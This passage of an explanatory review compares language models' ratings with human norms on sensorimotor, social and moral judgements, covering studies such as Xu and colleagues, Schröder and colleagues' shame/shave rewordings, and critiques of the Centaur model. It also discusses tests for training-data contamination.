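To set a standard, they correlated the ratings of pairs of individual people. They then tested whether each model's ratings had lower correlations with those of individual people. The table shows, for each model, the number of dimensions on which its correlations with people were not significantly lower than the correlations between people.

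| Model | General dimensions | Senses | Parts of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

This standard is lenient, because a model that gives roughly average answers has an advantage over any one person. It was also easier to meet on the senses and the body, because smaller samples make a real difference harder to detect. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people for each general dimension, but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each part of the body. The models still did worse on the senses and the body, so the decline is probably real. It also remained when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were.

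GPT-4 looks better by the sizes of the gaps than by the counts. For hearing, its correlations with people were 1.11 standard deviations below those between two people. Among the five body parts, the largest gap was 0.36, for the torso. GPT-3.5 was much further behind, with a gap of 2.79 for taste.

### Comparing whole maps of words

A model can do fairly well on each dimension and still get the relations between words wrong. Representational similarity analysis checks for this by comparing how far apart words are across several ratings at once. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with pasta, noodles and roses. Here are invented ratings, from 0 to 5, for the three words.

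| Word | Smell (people) | Taste (people) | Smell (model) | Taste (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| noodles | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| roses | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The model's correlation with people is 0.87 for smell and 0.54 for taste. The next step is to treat each word's ratings as its position on a map and measure the distance between every two words:

distance = √[(difference in smell)² + (difference in taste)²]

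| Pair | Distance (people) | Distance (model) |
|---|---|---|
| pasta and noodles | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| noodles and roses | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| pasta and roses | 5.4 | 1.4 |

People's ratings put pasta close to noodles, while the model's put it closer to roses than to noodles. The last step is to correlate the two columns of distances, which here gives a rank correlation of −0.5.

Xu and colleagues put all the ratings on a common scale and built such maps for the general dimensions, the senses and the parts of the body. The two GPT models matched individual people only slightly less well on the senses than on the general dimensions (*d* = −0.13), but much less well on the parts of the body (*d* = −1.87). The Google models matched people much less well on both the senses (*d* = −2.46) and the parts of the body (*d* = −2.24) than on the general dimensions.

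The paper's main text does not report how well two people's maps match each other. If people disagree more about bodily actions than about smells, any model will match individuals less well on bodily actions, even if its ratings are excellent. That could explain why the drop of 1.87 looks so much worse than GPT-4's small gaps on the separate parts of the body, although GPT-3.5's poorer ratings also contribute to the drop.

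### What training on images changed

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and Google did the same with Gemini, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 learned from text only. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so its better ratings don't by themselves show that images helped.

Xu and colleagues reasoned that training on images should help most on dimensions related to vision, while a generally better model should improve on all dimensions. In the human norms, the correlation with vision was 0.69 for imageability and 0.62 for concreteness, but only 0.01 for taste and 0.02 for the torso. They then tested whether the models had improved more on the dimensions more closely related to vision. The strength of a dimension's relation to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 per cent from PaLM 2 to Gemini.

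This is suggestive, but it doesn't hold model size constant. If people write more about how things look than how they taste, extra text could also help most on vision. Images also can't easily explain GPT-4's progress on taste, where the gap from individual people was 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 and 0.05 for GPT-4.

In a 2026 study, Chlapanis and colleagues had models rate nouns on five sensory scales. The ratings from Qwen3 8B, a text-only model from Alibaba, had an average correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings, compared with 0.30 for Qwen3-VL 8B, a model of similar size that also accepts images. This shows that a model can rate sensory properties well without images. Access to images may not be why Qwen3-VL 8B did worse, because the two models also differ in other ways.

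### The colour wheel and the pitch spiral

Marjieh and colleagues got much more encouraging results by instead asking GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge how similar two colours, sounds or tastes are from written descriptions. The researchers described colours by hex code, the six-character code that web designers use, and musical notes by frequency. They averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with human judgements.

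| What was compared | Best GPT model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre (the character of a sound) | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The result for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch. The researchers had collected both datasets themselves, so the models could not have been trained on them.

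Another method turned similarity ratings into maps, with similar items close together. GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel. For pitch, similarity fell as notes moved further apart but rose again at an octave, where one frequency is double the other. The map made from GPT-3's pitch ratings was a spiral that completes one turn per octave, which is also how psychologists represent human judgements of pitch.

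When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the hex codes with ordinary colour names, GPT-4's correlation with people was still 0.79. Names don't allow arithmetic, so this result counts against the objection that the models simply calculated their answers from the codes and frequencies. When GPT-4 was given pictures of the colours instead, the correlation was 0.77, so seeing them didn't help. GPT-4's improvement over the earlier models was also no greater for colour than for pitch or taste, which is evidence against Xu and colleagues' account of image training.

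Arithmetic is harder to rule out as an explanation for GPT-4's pitch ratings. The researchers shifted each frequency slightly so that it no longer matched a standard note, and GPT-4's correlation rose from 0.92 to 0.95. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was looking notes up in a remembered table, but it could still have calculated ratios, because two shifted notes an octave apart have a ratio very close to 2. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons with an exact ratio of 2. It may have been applying music theory, which people have written down in great detail.

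That helps to reconcile the two studies. Musicians, phoneticians and designers have described pitch, consonants and colour systematically, but no textbook explains how strongly people experience "market" through smell. Marjieh and colleagues' datasets also don't cover bodily movement, on which Xu and colleagues found that the GPT models did worst.

The studies also use different standards. Marjieh and colleagues treat their correlations as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, so they count 0.54 on taste as a success because language must contain some information about taste. Xu and colleagues ask whether a model matches people as well as another person would, and a model can fall short of that even if it carries a good deal of perceptual information.

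Even for colour, good similarity judgements did not guarantee good answers to other questions. When GPT-4 chose from 15 names for each of 330 colours, its most frequent answer was "turquoise" for 46 of them, compared with only 15 for people.

### Words in context, and newer models

People and models may disagree about some single words because they are rating different meanings. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, describe the human ratings of ambiguous words in context that Trott had used to test GPT-4. At least ten students rated each of the 448 sentences. For "jam" in "It was a traffic jam", one of the eleven ratings differed by 4.25 points, out of a possible five, from the Lancaster rating of "jam" alone. Ratings of a word by itself mostly reflected its more common meaning.

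The students agreed with one another less about actions than about perception. The average rank correlation between one student's ratings and the others' was 0.47 for actions and 0.64 for perception. GPT-4's ratings of these sentences also matched people's less well for actions. Trott and Bergen suggest that text may contain less information about actions, or that the human ratings of actions may be noisier.

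The noise alone is probably too small to explain a large gap. If individual deviations are independent, an agreement of 0.47 implies that the average of ten people's ratings correlates at about 0.89 with the average of an unlimited number. For perception, the figure is about 0.95. Even a perfect model would therefore score about 0.06 lower on actions than on perception. The loss may be greater for some parts of the body. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reliability of people's ratings was 0.95 for taste but only 0.70 for the head. The highest correlation to expect from a perfect model is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.97 for taste and 0.84 for the head.

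Trott and Bergen tested only GPT-4 and called its performance a "floor" because newer models may do better. Chlapanis and colleagues' results support this for the senses but not for movement. On the five sensory scales, ratings from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had average correlations of 0.85 to 0.88 with people's ratings. On the only movement scale, which measured how much a noun relates to "self-motion", the correlations were 0.39, 0.43 and 0.12, respectively.

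The much smaller Gemma 3 12B did best on self-motion, at 0.69. A small model should not have done so well if text and images held too little information about movement. The larger models may have understood the question differently, since "self-motion" could mean moving one's own body or a thing's ability to move by itself. One scale is too little evidence to conclude that current models are poor at rating movement in general.

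### The clock on the mantelpiece

People also have bodily intuitions about phrases that do not name a sense or a movement. For example, "stand firm" suggests resistance, and "stand at attention" suggests being upright. In *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, Wicke and Wachowiak (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models a task in which people had rated such phrases for five ideas like these, including balance and verticality. GPT-4's average correlation with people was 0.63 for 32 phrases with "stand", and 0.55 in a similar task for phrases with "on".

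One of GPT-4's errors concerned the phrase "the clock stands on the mantle", which people rated 4.46 out of 7 for balance on average and GPT-4 rated 1. A clock on a mantelpiece obviously has to balance, so hardly anyone would write that it does. But when the researchers put "stand in awe" in the same prompt, GPT-4 raised the clock's rating to 4. It evidently had some of the relevant information but did not use it when given the phrase alone. People in the original study rated many phrases and could compare them.

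Pictures did not help in a third task either. People had matched verbs such as "lifted" to simple drawings with arrows pointing up, down, left or right. GPT-4's choices between horizontal and vertical correlated with people's at about 0.82 when the options were typed arrow symbols, but the correlation was about 0.57 when the vision version of GPT-4 was given the actual drawings. Wicke and Wachowiak suggest that vision models learn mostly from natural images and are poor at interpreting abstract line drawings. The groups of human raters for "stand" and "on" were small (27 and 24 people), so the exact correlations for those phrases are uncertain.

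### Why the ratings fall short

Language models may give poor sensorimotor ratings because they lack grounding, but also because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Someone who describes a guest sitting down to dinner has no reason to mention that the guest's knees bend. Xu and colleagues suggest that such omissions may explain the poor results on movement, though they also suggest that movement may depend more on bodily experience than colour does.

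These explanations are hard to separate because both predict that a model trained on text will lack information about the body. But if the problem is that writers leave out what is obvious, text that spelled it out would solve it, whereas a strict grounding theory predicts that no amount of text would be enough.

There is good evidence, though, that models often have information their ratings don't reflect. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, started with GPT-4o-mini, whose vision ratings were almost unrelated to people's (a correlation of −0.08) even though it can process images. They fine-tuned it on human ratings of English words and tested it on a separate set. The match between its map of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, and its ratings correlated above 0.8 with people's on seven of the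 eleven dimensions.

The model did not receive ratings for the test words during fine-tuning. To rate them, it had to connect them to the training words using what it had already learned, which for GPT-4o-mini includes images as well as text. This counts against a reply that a defender of grounding could make, that the fine-tuning supplied the missing experience because the ratings came from people with bodies. In another version, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on sensory ratings of Dutch words. The match between the model's and people's maps of bodily actions for English words still rose from 0.11 to 0.35.

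Chlapanis and colleagues found further signs of unused information inside two small Gemma models. They searched the models' internal activity for features that correlate with human ratings. For most dimensions, including sensory ones on which the models' own answers were poor, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. These correlations are partly due to luck, since the researchers picked the best of many features.

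Taste and smell remain hard to predict even with training. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation for taste only from 0.36 to 0.56, the lowest result of the eleven. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted their Chinese ratings from word representations learned from text. The average correlation was 0.62, about the same as the correlation between their ratings and an earlier set of human ratings, but the predictions were worse for taste and smell than for vision and hearing.

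Chen and colleagues' raters agreed very well about taste, so human disagreement can't explain the models' poor results on it. Wu and colleagues blame the distribution of the ratings. Most words have almost no taste or smell, so people rate them below 1, and a model has little to learn from the tiny differences among them. Those differences also affect the rank correlation, although it hardly matters whether people rate "justice" slightly higher for taste than "theory". A test restricted to foods and drinks would show whether models lack knowledge of taste.

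## Judgements about physical, social and moral situations

People can tell at a glance that a tower of blocks is about to fall, that a stranger is trying to help, or that an act was cruel. These judgements are as quick as ratings of single words, but they depend on how the parts of a scene relate. A language model may rate the words "beard", "elder" and "cut" much as people do but still misjudge whether it was wrong to cut off an elder's beard.

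### Falling blocks and colliding balls

Psychologists call people's everyday expectations about objects intuitive physics, and their sense of what others want or intend intuitive psychology. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on both, and on judgements of cause and effect, using pictures from earlier experiments. The models were GPT-4V (the vision version of GPT-4, from November 2023), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (from February 2024, added in a later version of the study), and three small open models, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2.

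For intuitive physics, the models and 107 people looked at 100 photographs of wooden block towers and said whether each tower was stable. One causal task was to judge how responsible one block was for holding up the others in a stack like those in the game Jenga. Another was to judge, from drawings of two colliding balls, whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A had not been there. In one of the psychology tasks, a red figure had ten moves to reach a star while a blue figure pushed or pulled boxes. The task was to judge whether blue was trying to help or hinder red, and whether red would have succeeded alone.

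The table shows how closely the best-matching model agreed with people, and how closely individual people agreed with the human average. The figures are square roots of the share of variance explained, so they can be read much like correlations.

| Judgement | Best model | Model and people | One person and the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tower stable? | GPT-4V | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| How responsible is this block? | GPT-4V | 0.16 | 0.52 |
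| Would ball B have gone through? | Fuyu | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Was blue helping or hindering? | Otter | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Would red have succeeded alone? | Claude 3 Opus | 0.18 | 0.83 |

No model fully captured people's behaviour in any of the three domains. Many answers did not vary. Fuyu and Claude 3 Opus gave every block a responsibility rating of 100, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter gave every block 50, and GPT-4V answered 100 to every question about what ball B would have done. In another task, people worked out from an astronaut's route which supplies the astronaut wanted most. The models' ratings accounted for at most 11 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

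Accuracy about physics did not ensure that a model's judgements matched people's. GPT-4V and Fuyu were nearly as accurate as people at predicting how many blocks would fall if one were removed, but GPT-4V's ratings of responsibility for the same stacks barely resembled people's ratings. People were right about the wooden towers only 66 per cent of the time, so a model that made no mistakes would also have been a poor substitute for them.

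Some of the failures may reflect poor perception more than poor judgement. Even GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus had trouble counting the boxes in the helping task, although there were never more than three. A model that can't find the boxes can't work out what blue was doing with them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models' ability to reason about causes and intentions, and these early vision models are a poor guide to current ones.

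*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) allows a more direct comparison of words and pictures. People had watched videos of 16 situations, such as a robot knocking a box off a table, and rated what the robot should do next, for example apologise, explain itself or ask for help. When GPT-4 was given short written descriptions of the situations, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's. When the vision version of GPT-4 was given frames and transcripts from the videos, the correlation was only 0.57, and the model described just half of the videos correctly. For instance, it noted that a robot had completed its task but missed how clumsily the robot had moved.

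Someone who writes that a robot "needs a long time, making unnecessary and slow movements" has already done part of the judging, by picking out what matters in the scene and leaving out the rest. Good agreement on written descriptions therefore does not guarantee good agreement on the scenes themselves.

### Robots, celebrities and German nouns

Wachowiak and colleagues also had models rate how desirable, intentional and surprising various acts were, such as a security robot grabbing a fleeing pickpocket. GPT-4's ratings again correlated highly with people's, at 0.83 on average. But people judge some acts differently depending on whether a human or a robot performs them, and GPT-4 mostly did not reproduce these differences. The differences between its ratings of human and robot acts correlated with people's at 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise.

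These results are compatible because the acts vary so much. A model can put them in nearly the right order without considering who performs them, and GPT-4 tended to give an act the same score whether a human or a robot performed it. Even a good model would do somewhat worse on differences than on single ratings, because each difference combines the errors of two ratings. Still, a psychologist who used GPT-4 to study attitudes to robots would have concluded that people hardly distinguish robots from humans, despite the correlation of 0.83.

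On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 also rated two options, saying what is happening and saying what the robot will do next, 1.8 points higher than people did on average. Asking it to reason step by step before answering lowered the correlations by 0.12 to 0.24. These results are for the June 2023 version, and newer reasoning models may differ.

Famous people are a more favourable case for language models, because so many writers have described them. Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities*, had ChatGPT-4 rate 226 public figures on a ten-item personality questionnaire. They asked it how far "most people" would agree with statements such as "I see Donald Trump as extraverted, enthusiastic", and started a new conversation for each question. The correlations between its ratings and the average ratings of 600 people ranged from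 0.76 for openness to 0.87 for agreeableness. For GPT-3.5, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.77.

Individual raters correlated with the human average at only 0.56 to 0.66. By the formula for averaging raters, ChatGPT-4 therefore matched the human average about as well as the averaged ratings of between two and seven people would, depending on the trait. It agreed with people slightly more about better-known figures.

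Part of this agreement may come from a general impression of whether someone is good or bad. ChatGPT-4's ten least agreeable figures include Charles Manson and Heinrich Himmler, and its ten most agreeable include Mother Teresa and Anne Frank. A few months earlier, *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) had predicted the same human ratings from GPT-3's internal representations of each name, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.88. Controlling for demographics and how likeable people found each figure lowered the correlations to 0.53 to 0.70. The predictions still contain a good deal of information beyond general likeability, but a researcher who needs two equally likeable politicians who differ in conscientiousness should expect accuracy nearer the lower range.

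Agreement can also depend on how much detail the researcher needs. *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics* (Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen, 2025) compared human and model ratings of 116 German nouns and noun phrases for people, such as the words for "movie star" and "ancestor". Raters labelled each item as associated with a man, a woman or neither, and then rated how strongly, from 1 to 5. Each item received 33 human answers and 33 from each model. The table counts the most frequent label for each item.

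| Rater | Man | Woman | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (one tie) | 39 | 11 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 16 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36 | 13 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 111 | 5 | 0 |

The small model is useless for this purpose, but the two larger ones come close to the human totals. Even they rarely gave an association a strength of 1 or 2, though, while people used the whole scale. A linguist looking for nouns with a weak male association would find very few in the models' ratings. Lang and colleagues used the models' labels only to divide the nouns among four questionnaires, so that no participant would see mostly "male" or mostly "female" words, and then relied on the human answers.

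### How moral judgements reached 0.95

The best-known figure in this field is a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and the human averages. Dillion and colleagues reported it at the start of their discussion of replacing human participants. They took 464 scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car, and GPT-3.5 rated them after receiving 16 other scenarios as examples. In one of the datasets, the correlation was above 0.93 for both genders and every age group.

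The disagreements between people and GPT-3.5 involved conflicting loyalties. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5's judgements of killing enemies in war were harsher than people's.

A correlation this high is easier to reach if most of the scenarios are plainly good or plainly bad. Schröder and colleagues collected new human ratings for thirty of them, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The 16 good deeds had averages between 2.4 and 3.4, and the 14 bad ones between −3.5 and −2.0. A rule that gave every good deed one rating and every bad deed a lower one would correlate with these averages at 0.99, the same as GPT-4o-mini's ratings did.

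GPT-4o-mini did much worse within each group. Its ratings had almost no correlation with people's for the good deeds (about −0.1) and a correlation of about 0.56 for the bad deeds. These figures are rough because the groups had only 16 and 14 items, and the full set of 464 may include more intermediate cases. Even so, a psychologist matching two lists of equally bad deeds would be relying on a correlation closer to 0.56 than to 0.99.

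Studies that found weaker agreement tended to use harder cases, stricter measures, or both. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of blame for car crashes, cites two of them. Nie and colleagues (2023) found less than 50 per cent agreement between people and models, including GPT-4, on whether acts were morally permissible. Takemoto (2024) gave models the choices from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a driverless car must hit one group or another. Like people, the models preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but they favoured less fit people over fitter ones.

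Dilemmas like these pit one consideration against another, so the average human ratings often lie near the middle of the scale, where a small error can change a verdict. Suppose people rate four acts at 0.8, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.9, and a model rates each a point lower, at −0.2, −0.6, −1.3 and −1.9. The correlation is 1. But if positive ratings count as "permissible", two of the acts are permissible by people's ratings and none by the model's, so the verdicts match on only half the acts. On the thirty clear-cut scenarios, the same error would not change any verdicts.

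A correlation of 0.95 and agreement below 50 per cent may therefore both accurately describe models that can tell good from bad but are much less reliable on close cases.

### Shame and shave

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the high agreement depended on familiar wording. They rewrote the thirty scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words. For example, they changed "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him."

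Four hundred people in the United States each rated either the original or the altered items, assigned at random. Excluding those who failed an attention check left 374. People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 for the original to 0.48 for the altered version. GPT-4o-mini's rating only moved from −3.90 to −3.82, so it judged a shave almost as harshly as the original act. When the finder of an expensive briefcase looked for its key instead of its owner, people's average rating fell from 3.36 to −0.47, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly from 3.64 to 3.74.

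The researchers tested four models, giving each some rated scenarios as examples and averaging ten answers per item. One was Centaur, which its developers made by training Llama 3.1 70B on psychology experiments.

| Rater | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
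| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Centaur's ratings changed only about half as much as people's, and it did no better than the Llama model it was built from. A statistical test confirmed that the rewording affected Centaur and people differently. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar strings of words, not to similar meanings, and that psychologists should not use them as participants.

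The results support a narrower conclusion, because Llama and Centaur did respond to many of the changes, which they could not have done if they had relied only on the words the altered items shared with the originals. The fall in the correlations also exaggerates the problem, because people's averages for the altered items are much closer together (a standard deviation of 1.3, compared with 2.9 for the originals), which alone lowers a correlation. But the models' errors were also larger on the altered items. For example, the answer of −3.82 for a shave is 4.3 points from people's average.

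Alternatively, the models may have treated the odd wording as a mistake. People who type "shave" where "shame" would make more sense often mean "shame", and a chatbot is more useful if it can guess what they meant. The instructions said that strange words were not errors, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The researchers wrote the altered items to expose a weakness, so the correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 don't estimate how well models rate moral scenarios in general. The models are also old. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the four by Schröder and colleagues' ranking, is a small model from 2024, and larger or newer models might distinguish shaving from shaming. A psychologist can check this by running the same thirty pairs on the model they plan to use.

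### What Centaur's developers claim

Centaur's developers made the strongest claim for any model as a stand-in for human participants. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in July 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues wrote that it can predict and simulate human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". They trained it on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, then lists which one the participant chose each time and what it paid. They trained the model to predict only the participants' choices, not the surrounding text.

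The developers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned these people's actual choices a typical probability of 0.64, compared with 0.56 for the original Llama and 0.57 for the models psychologists designed for particular tasks. It predicted better than those specialised models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. It predicted people's choices better than Llama when a familiar task about spaceships was changed to be about magic carpets, when a choice between two options became a choice among three, and when the task was logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training. They also report good results on moral decisions from the Moral Machine experiment. In another study, Centaur correctly predicted 64 per cent of human players' moves but 35 per cent of those of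 an artificial player with matched statistics; people also predict human players better. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this means Centaur has picked up on things that are important for human cognition.

Centaur's developers acknowledge that their data come largely from experiments on learning and decision-making, that the participants are mostly Western and educated, and that they have yet to add social psychology. Rating how ethical it is to shave someone is well outside that training. But the task can be expressed in natural language, so Schröder and colleagues' experiment, which Centaur failed, is a fair test of the claim as worded.

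A second challenge concerns the experiments that Centaur predicts best. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) removed the instructions from four of these experiments, leaving only the record of what each participant saw and chose. Centaur still predicted the choices better than the specialised models on all four, and it did so again when they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J. When they left only the choices, it still did better on two of the four. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers, and does not really understand the tasks.

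The test with the false order is the least convincing part. Centaur is meant to predict what the participant will do next, and the record after the order contained participants' real choices, which included other keys. Those choices were evidence that the participants were not following the order, so good predictions would not follow it either. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using the instructions to some extent.

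Much of Centaur's success may come from being given a person's earlier choices, and a psychologist who asks how wrong a new act is has no earlier choices to give it. Its developers also ran some simulations in which Centaur continued from its own answers, and in one gambling task it scored about as well as people (54.1 points on average against 52.8). But that result is only about gambling, and Centaur's advantage over Llama disappeared on Schröder and colleagues' moral ratings.

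Other critics deny that predicting behaviour well would make Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. The objection about mechanism matters little for norms, but a model with a superhuman memory would be a poor substitute for people when their answers depend on forgetting.

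Centaur's developers had not replied to questions about Liu and Ding's findings when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* in 2026. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and so had not refuted the broader programme. He said they had still done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

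### Testing for contamination

The beard scenario was published before any of these models existed, so contamination is possible. A model's training data may include the human ratings, which the model can repeat, or only the scenario and what people have written about it, from which the model can learn which answer goes with those words. In both cases, the model will agree with people more on published items than on new ones, and researchers usually want a model for new ones.

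ChatGPT-4's ratings of Donald Trump would be contaminated if the model had learned the average scores that the 600 raters gave him. Other reading about an item does not necessarily count as contamination. The model had certainly read many opinions of Trump, but so had the raters, and the ratings are meant to reflect those opinions.

The cleanest test for memorization uses unpublished human data. Wachowiak and colleagues collected their own ratings of what a robot should do next and ran the models before releasing the ratings, so GPT-4's correlation of 0.82 with them can't come from memorized answers. Once a dataset is published, it no longer provides this test for later models, because they may have trained on it.

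Researchers can also write a new scenario and give it to people and models at the same time. Chu and colleagues had found that GPT-4, like people in earlier studies, blamed a driverless system more than a human driver for the same crash. They then wrote a new scenario in which a supermarket's delivery vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. On a blame scale from 1 to 10, people gave the human driver an average of 5.24 and the driverless vehicle 6.73. GPT-4 gave 3.80 and 6.72. It had not seen the scenario before and still blamed the driverless vehicle more, as people did, but the gap between its ratings was about twice as large as theirs. GPT-3.5 had shown no such bias in blame on one of the published scenarios but showed it on the new one, which is the opposite of what contamination would predict.

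When only published items are available, one way to test for memorisation is to reword them without changing their meaning. If the model has memorised the original sentences, its agreement with people should fall. When Wachowiak and colleagues reworded their published scenarios, GPT-4's average correlation with people's judgements fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. This rules out dependence on the exact wording, though a model could still recognise a familiar story in new words.

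The second is to keep the words and change the meaning, as Schröder and colleagues did. Here the model's ratings should change along with people's. Ratings that stay the same are a warning, but they don't show the cause. GPT-4o-mini may have condemned the shave because it remembered the scenario about shaming, or because almost everything people write about cutting off an elder's beard makes it sound like an assault. Researchers could separate these explanations by inventing new pairs of scenarios. If models miss the change of meaning just as often in the new pairs, memory of the published items is not the cause.

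Other checks look for signs of memorisation in the model itself. Text that a model has memorised becomes very predictable after the first few words, much as people can finish a proverb once they recognise it. Binz and colleagues used LogProber, a method based on this pattern, to check every type of experiment in their data for memorised material. Such methods need the model's probabilities for the words of the prompt, which companies often don't reveal. They also can't detect whether the model has memorised ratings stored separately from the text.

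Human ratings are often stored separately from the items they rate. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues argue that their results are free of contamination because the human answers to their picture tasks are in separate data files, which someone would have had to match to the images before a model could learn from them. That makes memorisation unlikely, and the models' poor results give no sign of it. The argument is weaker where a paper prints each scenario beside its average rating, as Schröder and colleagues' paper now does for all thirty pairs. If a future model gives the shave scenario a rating of 0.48, it may have understood the scenario or learned the rating from the published table.

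## Disagreement among people and whose judgement a model gives

Researchers usually compare a model's ratings with people's average ratings, which don't show how much the raters disagreed. Kello and colleagues compared models with people on both the average ratings and the amount of disagreement.

### Averages and spreads

About 33 people rated each of the 390 words on most of the 11 dimensions, and 22 rated each word on social relevance. The researchers ran each model ten times and shuffled the word list for each run, because human raters also see words in random order and may compare each word with earlier ones. They then correlated the mean and standard deviation of each model's ten ratings of a word with the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings.

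About half of the newer models' correlations with people's mean ratings were above 0.9, but the results were weakest for arousal, dominance and humour. Kello and colleagues suspect that the definitions were ambiguous. The definition of humour, for example, covered both "hilarious" and "laughable". Such ambiguity makes raters disagree, and across dimensions the models matched people less well where people disagreed more (*r* = −0.32).

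That relationship accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Some of the relationship may come from the rating scales. People rated arousal and dominance from 1 to 9 and most other dimensions from 1 to 7, and a longer scale leaves more room for disagreement. Noise in the human averages explains little of it, because an average of 33 ratings is quite stable even when individuals agree poorly.

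The standard deviations of the models' ratings matched those of people's ratings much less well than the averages did, with correlations from about 0.0 to 0.5 depending on the model and the dimension. Most of the variation in a model's ratings came from shuffling the lists. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation by only 18 to 25 per cent for the GPT models and 4 per cent for Gemini. The models' standard deviations therefore mostly measure how much a word's rating changes with the words listed around it. That change may be larger for words with several meanings, as human disagreement is, but a psychologist who wants to exclude words that people disagree about, such as "deed", can't rely on a model to find them.

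### Evidence against memorised norms

The high correlations would be less impressive if the models had memorised the published norms. Kello and colleagues allowed decimals in the answers so that a model could reproduce a published mean exactly, but the models answered almost entirely in whole and half numbers. This rules out exact recall, but the models could still have recalled the means and rounded them, since models tend to prefer whole numbers.

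The match in spread is harder to explain by memorisation. The Glasgow Norms give each word's mean and standard deviation but no individual ratings. Even if a model had memorised a standard deviation, there is no known way for it to vary its answers to separate queries by that amount.

Another experiment used the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms. The models rated words in the lists that the original raters had seen, and also in new lists that each grouped words with similar human ratings for vision or for the mouth. The new lists raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.61 for vision and from 0.46 to 0.59 for the mouth. If the models were recalling published ratings, the original lists should have worked at least as well.

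Kello and colleagues conclude that the surrounding words help a model calibrate its use of the scale. But they had sorted the words by their human ratings, so being in a list of highly visual words was a clue to each word's rating. The result is still evidence against simple recall, but it doesn't provide a way to get better ratings, because people have to rate the words before they can be sorted this way.

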